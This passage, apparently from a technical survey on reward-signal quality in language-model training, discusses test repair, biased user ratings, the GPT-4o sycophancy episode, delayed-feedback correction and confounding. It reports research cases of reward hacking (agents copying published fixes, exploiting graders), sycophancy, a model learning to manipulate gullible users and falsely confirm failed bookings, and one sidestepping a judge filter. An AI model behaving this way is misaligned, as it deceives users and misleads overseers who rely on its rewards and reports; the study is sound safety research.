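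For software, it often makes more sense to repair the tests. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. This count predicted which problems would produce false positives in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst test suites out of 250 would remove about half of the false positives. Gupta and Joshi describe more secure graders for agents that use tools, which cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success rate. However, they tested agents that were already trained, and a policy in training has many more chances to find exploits that the repair missed.

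Fixing false negatives can make exploitation easier. One system uses a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejects. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% slower. But the model can wrongly accept some of these answers, and the study did not report how often it does so. In another study, a judge was more accurate than the rules on a fixed set of answers. Training with it went well until about step 450, when the observed reward began to diverge from the true reward.

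Another weakness of repairs made before training is that the developer can test them only against the policy that exists at the time. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that some gaps appear only after tens of updates. Its method looks for suspicious passing attempts during training, partly by comparing how programs from the same group behave on extra inputs. A separate agent then repairs the tests without changing the task description. The exploit stops earning a reward, so the policy should gradually abandon it, even though the method does not penalise the attempt that exposed the gap.

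Some developers combine several of these measures. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's language model, describes coding agents that found a published fix and copied it instead of writing their own. The copied patch is correct and passes every test, so better tests would not catch it. The developers prepared the environments to counter such leaks, searched them for other exploits, and audited attempts throughout training. Before reinforcement learning, they also trained the model on examples made from earlier cases of reward hacking, so that it would be less likely to cheat from the start.

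## Bias in what users report

Users rate very few outputs and choose which ones, whereas a verifier scores every output it receives. A thumbs-up therefore depends on who chose to rate and how much they knew at the time, as well as on how good the output was. These influences cause systematic errors, and an agent can learn to exploit several of them.

### Who rates, and when

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's programmers use. The 372 developers in the sample rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and those ratings came from 2% of conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an even lower rate for Meta AI, a consumer chatbot, where about 0.1% of messages receive a heart.

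A large service still collects plenty of ratings at these rates, so scarcity alone would do little harm if the raters were a random sample of users. But suppose that a share s of users are satisfied, that satisfied users leave a rating with probability a, and that dissatisfied users leave one with probability b. If everybody rates honestly, the share of ratings that are positive is

s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

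The table works this out for some invented figures.

| | Satisfied users | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 47% |
| Better answers | 95% | 0.1% | 1% | 66% |
| Same answers, more prompting to praise | 90% | 0.2% | 1% | 64% |

Halving the number of dissatisfied users improves the ratings about as much as doubling satisfied users' willingness to rate. The ratings alone cannot show which happened, and the second may be much easier for a policy to achieve.

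Han and colleagues found that users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts mostly in companionable chats, recommendations and personal writing, often to close a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, counting every message without a heart as a negative example. They then trained versions of Llama 3 70B with different weights on this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

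| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The 28% increase in hearts amounts to only about 280 more per million messages. Training also changed the tone of messages that received no hearts, and heart counts provide no direct evidence of what readers thought of those messages.

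Hearts do carry some information. Users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, and the scores from Meta's reward model correlated at 0.95 with the heart rates of ten earlier chatbot versions. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised correct refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped.

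*LADDER* (2026), which studies how well models assess their own ability from feedback, finds that the answers users comment on are unusually inaccurate. Replacing the comments with verified labels corrects wrong ratings but does not make this sample of answers representative. The sample can also change over time. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings.

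### Reading replies instead of ratings

Developers can get more feedback by analysing users' follow-up messages. Nam and colleagues had a language model rate the sentiment of each one, which gave a positive or negative signal for about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The model's labels matched those of human readers in 85% of negative cases but only 69% of positive ones. At first the model often mistook pasted error messages for annoyance, so the researchers had to separate the programmer's own words from the logs.

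Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on how researchers define it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 109 public conversations by hand and found feedback in 73 of 108 second messages from users. It counted a rephrased request or a question about a missing detail as negative feedback, even when the user sounded content. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of this feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would probably do better, but it would still have to classify ambiguous messages such as "make the button green", which may or may not be a complaint.

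Users rarely gave praise. In conversations from a site where people compare chatbots, Liu and colleagues found users congratulating models for complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety rules. In conversations from a free chatbot for everyday tasks, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests. Whether praise is a good or bad signal could therefore depend on the product.

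### What a user can judge at the time

Even a careful user can rate only what is visible at the time, so their rating would miss the date repair's failure on 29 February. Nam and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, noting that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer that is hard to follow or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

Ratings also capture less considered opinions than conversations do. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), the ratings users gave a model just after chatting with it were much more lenient than their answers to an interviewer, and the two correlated only weakly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference datasets usually record the prompt, the responses, the choice and often the time, but little else. Developers then treat disagreement as noise around one stable preference. If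 people choose differently when tired or upset, collecting more ratings under the same conditions will not average out the effect.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this problem, used a model to classify more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The model flagged conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, made moral judgments on the user's behalf, or scripted a personal decision such as how to end a relationship. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, and users often expressed regret in these conversations.

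The pattern suggests that ratings reflect harm only once users have noticed it, but the evidence is correlational. The ratings covered whole conversations, the classifier made mistakes, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

### Why ratings reward agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured its effect on people who discussed a personal conflict with an AI. Compared with other replies, sycophantic ones made people rate the response 0.38 points higher in quality and raised their intention to use the AI again by 0.51 points. They also made people 1.08 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.53 points less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who saw only the quality ratings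 and the intention to return would conclude that the sycophantic model was better.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the route from biased comparisons to a biased reward and then to the policy. The standard mathematics of training with a KL penalty shows why a slight bias can have a large effect. The policy that best balances the reward against staying close to its starting model is

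π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model, r(y) is the reward for reply y, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that two replies are equally good but one agrees with the user, and that raters choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. A standard reward model will learn to score it log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 higher. If β is 0.05, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.20/0.05), or about 55. A model that agreed in 10% of such cases would then agree in 86%. With twice the penalty, it would agree in 45%. Developers usually stop well short of the optimum, but the direction is the same.

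Other parts of the reward can limit this bias. Sharma and colleagues used an Anthropic preference model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to pick the best of up to 32 Claude replies to prompts that invited disempowering answers. This selection neither raised nor lowered the share of such answers by much, whereas raw user ratings would suggest an increase.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

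An OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested individually. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

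OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model looked good before release, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no deployment test for it. The company decided to release the model based on the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions.

OpenAI's A/B tests had the same weakness as Cursor's tests of Composer, because they relied partly on the kind of signal used in training. OpenAI says its measures include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users who reward flattery in the training data will probably also reward it in the tests.

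OpenAI began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its review process so that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination can block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

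This is the best-documented case of user ratings contributing to a failure in a major product, but it does not show how much they contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward. It also noted that the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Four biases in Meta's social chatbots

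*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes more precisely how ratings mislead a reward model. It covers 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The Meta team trained models to predict users' reactions, such as whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and found four biases.

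| What users did | What the predictor learned to favour |
|---|---|
| Skipped the rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, then rated the final answer | Long answers over questions |
| Gave a thumbs-up at the end, amid thanks and good wishes | Flattery and farewells |
| Gave different proportions of positive and negative ratings in different uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation | Signs of a highly rated use, whatever the quality of the reply |
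| Reacted to the conversation as a whole | A good mood in earlier turns over a good latest reply |

The first bias could particularly harm a coding agent. Asking whether 03/04 means 3 April or 4 March may prevent a serious bug, but the programmer has little reason to reward the question. If the programmer rates only the final code, training will favour guessing the date format over asking about it.

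When training compares several replies to the same prompt, subtracting their mean score removes whatever the last two biases add equally to every reply. It does not remove the effects of flattery or premature answers, which differ between replies. This comparison is rarely possible in live use, so all four biases affect the update there.

Nie and colleagues chose not to use these predictors directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because the twelfth version of their model had overfitted a reward model and lost engagement. They used the predictors for continuing and for thumbs-up to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning. Their main reward came from trained annotators.

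A policy can keep a habit even after its reward is corrected. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute the rise to the earlier turns in the training prompts, whose style the policy imitates.

### Learning which users to mislead

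The biases described so far push a model towards behaviour that most raters like. A model that knows something about each user can earn more reward by treating users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its best- and worst-rated conversations, using a method that needs only a good or bad label for each one.

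The conversations covered four situations. Some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and others were undecided about a risky step, such as skipping essential medication. A third group asked political questions that revealed their own views. The rest asked the agent to make a booking, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. When all the simulated users gave feedback that the model could exploit, harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The agent endorsed drug use and extreme political views, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

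The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the first situation exploitable. The prompts included notes about each user's character, similar to a commercial chatbot's memory feature. After training, the model gave sensible advice to independent-minded users and harmful encouragement to gullible ones. In one matched pair, a chef described losing his temper at work and at home. The model urged the "independent" version of him to look for the causes of his anger, but told the "gullible" version that his family and staff were weak and needed to fear him.

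This behaviour does not show up in average scores. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as before training. Reading a random sample of conversations may also miss it. If 2% of users are vulnerable and one in 50 of their conversations touches on the weakness, harmful replies would appear in one conversation in 2,500, and a random sample of 1,000 would have a 67% chance of containing none.

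The researchers simulated these users and instructed them to reward harmful replies. The memory notes also made the vulnerable users easy to recognise. In further experiments where half the users were exploitable, the model could learn from subtler cues but sometimes had more trouble telling users apart. The study shows how training on such feedback can affect a model, but it doesn't measure how many real people give it. It is plausible that some do, since Sharma and colleagues found that users rate some harmful conversations favourably.

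### When a judge filters the training data

When a user praises an agent for encouraging drug use, an outside judge should be able to recognize that the praise is a bad training signal. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini screen each conversation and veto the harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a plain instruction, a longer list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In another variant, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid.

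Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked reliably in all four situations. With booking requests, filtering stopped the agent from lying about success, but the agent learned to discourage users from booking instead. When a film fan asked about a festival pass and the tool failed, the agent did not mention the error and suggested that subtitles could be tiring and that a shorter film or a trailer might be a better start. A judge is less likely to object to this considerate-sounding reply than to a false confirmation.

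The filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations about personal habits and politics, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking and advice conversations, the filter failed because the judge often did not detect the problem. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and a stronger one would catch more, but the policy would still receive its reward for whatever that judge missed.

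Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could give a developer false confidence.

### Faults that only the user can see

Even so, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) makes a strong case against trusting a good judge over the users. The paper was partly a response to Liu and colleagues, who had asked a strong model to rewrite responses that users had complained about. A reward model scored the rewrite based on the complaint higher than a fresh answer in only 19% of pairs. Training on such rewrites improved results on short questions but not on long, complex ones.

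Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected the evaluation was at fault. They took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and planted four kinds of error in each, such as a reversed condition or a missing safety detail. They then had a model try to improve each faulty answer, with or without simulated feedback that explained the fix. They repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. A separate check, with access to the feedback, was used to determine whether each revision had fixed the problem.

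The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other revision did not. It shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging without seeing the feedback, preferred the fixed answer. A tie counts as a failure.

| Errors and model making the revision | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
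| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped both models in both tests. Even when told only that something was wrong, Gemini fixed 3.4 percentage points more of the planted errors, and Qwen fixed 10.3 points more. The judge did worst on Gemini's revisions, where the remaining errors were ones that a strong model had failed to find on its own.

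A further test supports this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen in which only one revision had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without help, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to fix. The model thus had some of the same blind spots when judging as when writing. The revisions made without feedback also contained more stylistic changes, which the judge tended to favour over substantive corrections.

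The paper's title overstates the result, though. When the judge compared each original answer with its corrupted copy, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. It could detect these errors when little else differed, but missed them more often when a revision had changed many things.

The figures for real complaints are also much less certain than those for planted errors. Human annotators agreed closely with the automatic check on planted errors, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but kappa was only 0.24 on real complaints. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the check. For real complaints, "fixed" means that the revision did what the user asked, so a sycophantic revision would count as a success even if the user was wrong.

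Before this test, the researchers removed complaints that expressed a personal preference, such as asking for a vegan version of a recipe after requesting an ordinary one. Only 47.9% of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The researchers also left out praise, and they tested revisions rather than training. Their results support learning from specific complaints after some selection, but do not show that raw thumbs ratings are safe.

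### Keeping only what a judge agrees with

A common-sense filter would keep a user's correction only when a judge prefers the corrected answer. Among the real complaints in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem only with the user's help in 215 cases. The judge preferred the fix in 34% of them, so the filter would discard about 142. The noisy check may have inflated that number, but the filter would still mainly discard feedback that could teach the model something new. The feedback it kept would lean towards faults that models can already find.

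A developer who evaluated the result with a similar judge would have trouble noticing the damage. The agent trained on filtered feedback would match the judge's preferences better, while an agent that had learned from the discarded corrections might appear worse. The filter would also let through rewarded behaviour that the judge rates as harmless, such as talking a film fan out of a festival pass.

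Showing the reward model the user's feedback helps only partly. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model's preference for the rewrite based on feedback rose from 19% to 48% when it could see the feedback. The feedback may have helped the model detect a real fault, or the model may have deferred to the user. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for sycophancy.

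Requiring annotators to agree may not help much, at least for matters of taste. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on one randomly chosen opinion per pair. On a test set with unanimous labels, the first was right 70.9% of the time and the second 71.0%. They caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

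Praise and complaints call for different treatment. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, users rewarded behaviour that harmed them, so a judge had good reason to question the praise. In the complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, the user often knew something the judge did not. If a programmer says that the repaired function still misreads the company's dates and the judge finds nothing wrong with the code, the developer can test the function on the company's own files.

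## Delayed and confounded outcomes

A programmer can complain that a function misreads dates only after seeing it fail, and many faults appear only after the training system has recorded a score. Until a fault appears, the absence of a complaint counts in the agent's favour. Other scores are accurate and on time but still misleading, because the difficulty of the task affected both the agent's actions and their results. Most methods for handling these problems come from advertising, economics and medicine, and researchers have only recently begun to apply them to language models.

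### How a missing outcome becomes a good score

A live system typically stores an edit's revert status in a field that starts at "no" and changes to "yes" if a user undoes the edit. If a training program reads the field before the user reverts the edit, it scores the edit as a success, the same as one that users keep.

Suppose that users eventually revert 30% of an agent's edits, and that the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 48 hours. If a user is going to revert an edit at some point, the chance that it has happened within e hours is

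θ(e) = 1 − exp(−e/48)

After 5 hours θ is 9.9%, so users have reverted about 3% of edits (0.3 × 9.9%). The system scores the other 97% as good, although users will later revert 28% of them. In the terms used for random errors, the false-positive rate is 90% and J is only 0.1.

These errors are random only if all bad edits have the same delays, and in practice the delay depends on the fault. If users take an hour on average to revert a crash and 30 days to revert a silent miscalculation, a system that reads labels after 5 hours catches 99% of the crashes and 0.7% of the miscalculations. An agent could then raise its reward by wrapping risky code in an error handler that hides the crash, because the penalty for the remaining fault would arrive too late to count.

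### Correcting for outcomes not yet seen

Advertisers have a similar problem, because a customer may buy something days after clicking on an advertisement. *Dual Learning Algorithm for Delayed Conversions* (Saito, Morishita and Yasui, 2019) divides each observed purchase by θ, its chance of having been observed so far. If γ is the chance that the event ever happens, the chance of having observed it so far is θγ, and dividing by θ gives γ. In the example, each revert seen within 5 hours counts as 10.1 reverts, which turns the observed 3% into the correct 30%.

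The reward is then +1 for an edit that nobody has reverted yet and −9.1 for one that somebody has reverted. The backward correction for random errors gives the same two values when the false-positive rate is 90.1%.

The correction increases the variance, as it does for random errors. Each record contributes a variance of γ(1/θ − γ) to the estimated revert rate. With complete information this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, but after 5 hours it is 2.94, so the developer needs 14 times as many records for the same precision. The table shows how the variance falls as the developer waits longer, and how many versions old the feedback is after each wait if the developer updates the agent every five hours.

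| Wait | Edits reverted so far | "Kept" edits that users will still revert | Weight of each revert | Records needed | Versions behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 3.0% | 27.9% | 10.1 | 14 times | 1 |
| 24 hours | 11.8% | 20.6% | 2.5 | 3.2 times | 5 |
| 48 hours | 19.0% | 13.6% | 1.6 | 1.8 times | 10 |
| 1 week | 29.1% | 1.3% | 1.03 | 1.04 times | 34 |

Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) describe the same dilemma in advertising, where waiting makes the labels more accurate but the data less fresh.

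The correction also depends on knowing the delays. If it assumes a mean delay of 48 hours but the true mean is 96, only 1.5% of edits would be reverted within 5 hours, and the corrected revert rate would be 15% instead of 30%. The system cannot detect this mistake from the early count, because a 30% revert rate with a mean delay of 48 hours and a 16% rate with a mean of 24 hours both produce about 3% after 5 hours.

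Saito and colleagues therefore train two models in turn, one for θ and one for γ, each using the other's latest estimates. They assume that the data include every feature that affects both the outcome and how soon it appears. They tested the method only on synthetic data. When the delays followed a normal distribution and the data covered two days or less, the method beat a model that assumes exponential delays, but it did worse than that model when the delays were exponential.

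Weighting cannot recover an outcome that had no chance of appearing. If the agent repairs the date function in March, θ for the 29 February fault stays practically zero for months, and there are no early failures to give extra weight to.

### Chapelle's delayed-feedback model

Another approach is to estimate how likely each missing outcome is to arrive. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, did this for purchases that can come up to a month after an advertisement. The model treats the eventual outcome as a hidden variable. One part predicts the probability p that the event will ever happen, and the other predicts the rate λ at which it happens if it is going to. Applied to edits, a revert seen after d hours has the likelihood

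p · λ · exp(−λd)

and an edit that nobody has reverted after e hours has the likelihood

1 − p + p · exp(−λe)

The last term is the chance that the revert hasn't happened yet but will. Dividing it by the whole expression gives the probability that users will still revert the edit. With p = 0.3 and a mean delay of 48 hours, this probability falls from 27.9% after 5 hours to 1.3% after a week, as in the table. Recent edits are therefore weak evidence of success, but they become more reliable as they age. Training alternates between estimating these probabilities and refitting both parts of the model.

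The exponential distribution assumes that an event that hasn't happened yet is equally likely to happen at any hour. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, point out that real delays are often periodic and vary from case to case. Their model lets the rate change freely over time, and it predicted purchases better on a real dataset. Code reverts are probably periodic too, since programmers work on weekdays and some functions run only at the end of a quarter.

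Late events may also differ in kind from early ones. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) raises this objection to methods that give extra weight to the events already seen. For example, giving ten times the weight to a crash noticed within an hour adds no information about silent miscalculations. The paper's method instead corrects the labels of individual cases that look negative so far.

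### Predicting long-term results from early signs

Some outcomes take so long that a developer has to decide without them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into a prediction of the late one. They use two datasets. A historical dataset contains the early outcomes S, the late outcome Y and background features X. An experiment contains S and X for people who did or did not receive some treatment, but not Y. The surrogate index is the average late outcome in the historical data for given early outcomes and features:

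μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a coding agent will increase the share of edits that are free of reported faults after six months. A linear model fitted to past data has a coefficient of 0.5 for surviving one week and 0.2 for passing code review. In an A/B test, the new version raises the share of edits that survive one week by 4 percentage points but lowers the share that pass review by 5. The predicted long-term effect is an increase of 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 percentage point.

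The method needs three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** once the recorded features are known, who gets the new version is unrelated to the outcomes they would have had. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** the version affects the late outcome only through the recorded early ones.
- **Comparability:** early outcomes predict late ones equally well in the historical data and in the experiment.

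Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California, with nine years of data from four places. They set aside the long-term outcomes for Riverside and predicted them using data from the other three. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare, the index came close to the programme's measured effect on long-term employment. Its standard errors were 35% smaller than those from waiting for the long-term data, because the index leaves out variation in the long-term outcome that the short-term outcomes do not explain.

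That result could be checked only because the late outcomes already existed. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions cannot be tested with the two datasets alone. They also show how a surrogate can fail, using advertising as an example. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without creating interest in the product, so an index based on clicks overestimates sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error.

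A surrogate index can also fail when an unrecorded factor affects both early and late outcomes. For example, careful teams may both review and maintain code well, which makes passing review look more valuable than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such confounding makes the index overestimate long-term effects. At worst, the index gets the sign wrong and predicts a long-term benefit from a change that increases users' engagement at first but later drives them away.

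*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change sign over time. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Using the early value of the long-term measure was often hard to improve on.

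The exceptions are worrying for developers of AI agents because they include changes to content quality. Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from its post ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, but within three months it had risen relative to a comparison group. An agent's training also changes the quality of what users receive, so a week of user activity could mislead developers in the same way.

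Some evidence suggests that a surrogate index can both measure effects and guide decisions. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from such an index became indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Targeting customers by the index also worked, whereas targeting them by revenue over one to six months did no detectably better than the existing policy. But Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison between targeting by the index and targeting by the true outcome had low statistical power.

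Using an index as a training reward is riskier than using it to judge one experiment. Each update pushes the agent toward behaviour that raises the early signs, including behaviour that never occurred in the historical data. This undermines both surrogacy and comparability. A workshop participant described a similar problem among people, in which a team learns that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 and starts sending notifications every seven days. The workshop's main advice was to run at least a few long experiments to check the index, because nothing else can replace them.

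### Letting evaluators see the consequences

Developers can also delay the rating until the evaluator has seen what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, and the agent can influence that expectation. A shopping assistant can therefore earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has the resolution the customer wants. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a language model simulates the customer's decision and its outcome before the evaluator gives a rating.

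In the main experiment, a simulated customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about three products only by asking the assistant. The researchers scored the result separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as assistants, using 10,000 comparisons per task, and used Llama-3.1-70B to simulate the customer, the evaluator and the outside world.

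When the evaluator rated immediately, satisfaction rose throughout training while the customer's actual benefit fell below zero. Both rose when the evaluator learned the outcome before rating. Liang and colleagues then tested the trained Llama-3-8B assistants with 200 people recruited online.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
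| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on end-of-conversation ratings would have shown almost no difference between these assistants, although one of them left most of its customers with regrets.

The result is strong for the simple situation tested. The study used ten scenarios with prewritten replies, and the outcome was one fact that the experimenters could reveal at once. People evaluated only the finished assistants, and a model provided all the training feedback. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages.

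They also argue that an inaccurate simulator need not give the agent a reason to mislead users, because the simulator's errors do not depend on what the agent told users. But a simulator can still miss faults. If the simulation never includes a leap day, the broken date repair gets a good hindsight rating. A coding agent's developer can often improve on a language model's guess by running the repaired function on every date of the next four years before asking for a rating.

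### When the task affects both the action and the result

Waiting does not help when a score is confounded. Suppose a coding agent works in two styles. In style A it writes a plan and tests before it edits, and in style B it edits straight away. Style A is better on both easy and hard tasks, but programmers mostly ask for it on hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
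| Style A | 190 of 200 (95%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |
| Style B | 720 of 800 (90%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

Style A looks 21 points worse overall because 80% of its tasks are hard, compared with 20% for style B. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A reward model that recognises the style but not the difficulty would learn to penalise planning and testing.

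The policy-gradient update is partly protected from confounding if the agent chooses the style itself. Given what it can see, the agent picks A or B at random, so over many records the update compares the styles on similar tasks. This protection does not apply when the programmer picks the style, or to a reward model or a filter trained on pooled logs.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

The propensity is the probability of an action given the recorded circumstances, and weighting each record by its inverse can remove the confounding. In the example, the propensity of style A is 0.2 on easy tasks and 0.8 on hard ones, so its easy tasks get a weight of 5 and its hard ones a weight of 1.25. Style B's weights are the other way round. The weighted success rates are

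A: (190 × 5 + 400 × 1.25) / 2,000 = 72.5%

B: (720 × 1.25 + 80 × 5) / 2,000 = 65%

Each style would achieve these rates on an even mix of easy and hard tasks. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) calls the result a "pseudo-population" in which the confounder, here difficulty, no longer influences the action.

However, the method is fragile because it corrects only for what the developer has recorded accurately. Suppose a random 5% of tasks have the wrong difficulty label. Weighting by the recorded difficulty then gives 68.9% for A and 69.0% for B, so A's advantage disappears. If 20% of the labels are wrong, A appears to do worse than B, with 62.6% against 76.0%. A developer who estimates difficulty from the length of the request could easily mislabel that many tasks.

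Weighting also requires overlap, which means that each action must sometimes occur in each situation. If programmers asked for style A on only 1% of easy tasks, each of those records would get a weight of 100, and a few lucky results could decide the comparison. If they never asked for style A on easy tasks, there would be no such records to weight.

Silence causes a further problem when the developer trains on signals such as users copying a response. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the product of two hidden facts, that the user liked the response and that the user was inclined to act. If p is the chance of liking it and t the chance of acting, a response that nobody copied was still a good one with probability

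p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose that users like 60% of responses and copy only responses they like. If they copy 80% of the factual answers they like, there is a 23% chance that they liked an answer they didn't copy. If they copy only 10% of the casual conversation they like, the chance is 57%. The formula is the same as Chapelle's, with the copying rate in place of the chance that an event has already happened, but here waiting never reveals whether a silent user liked the response.

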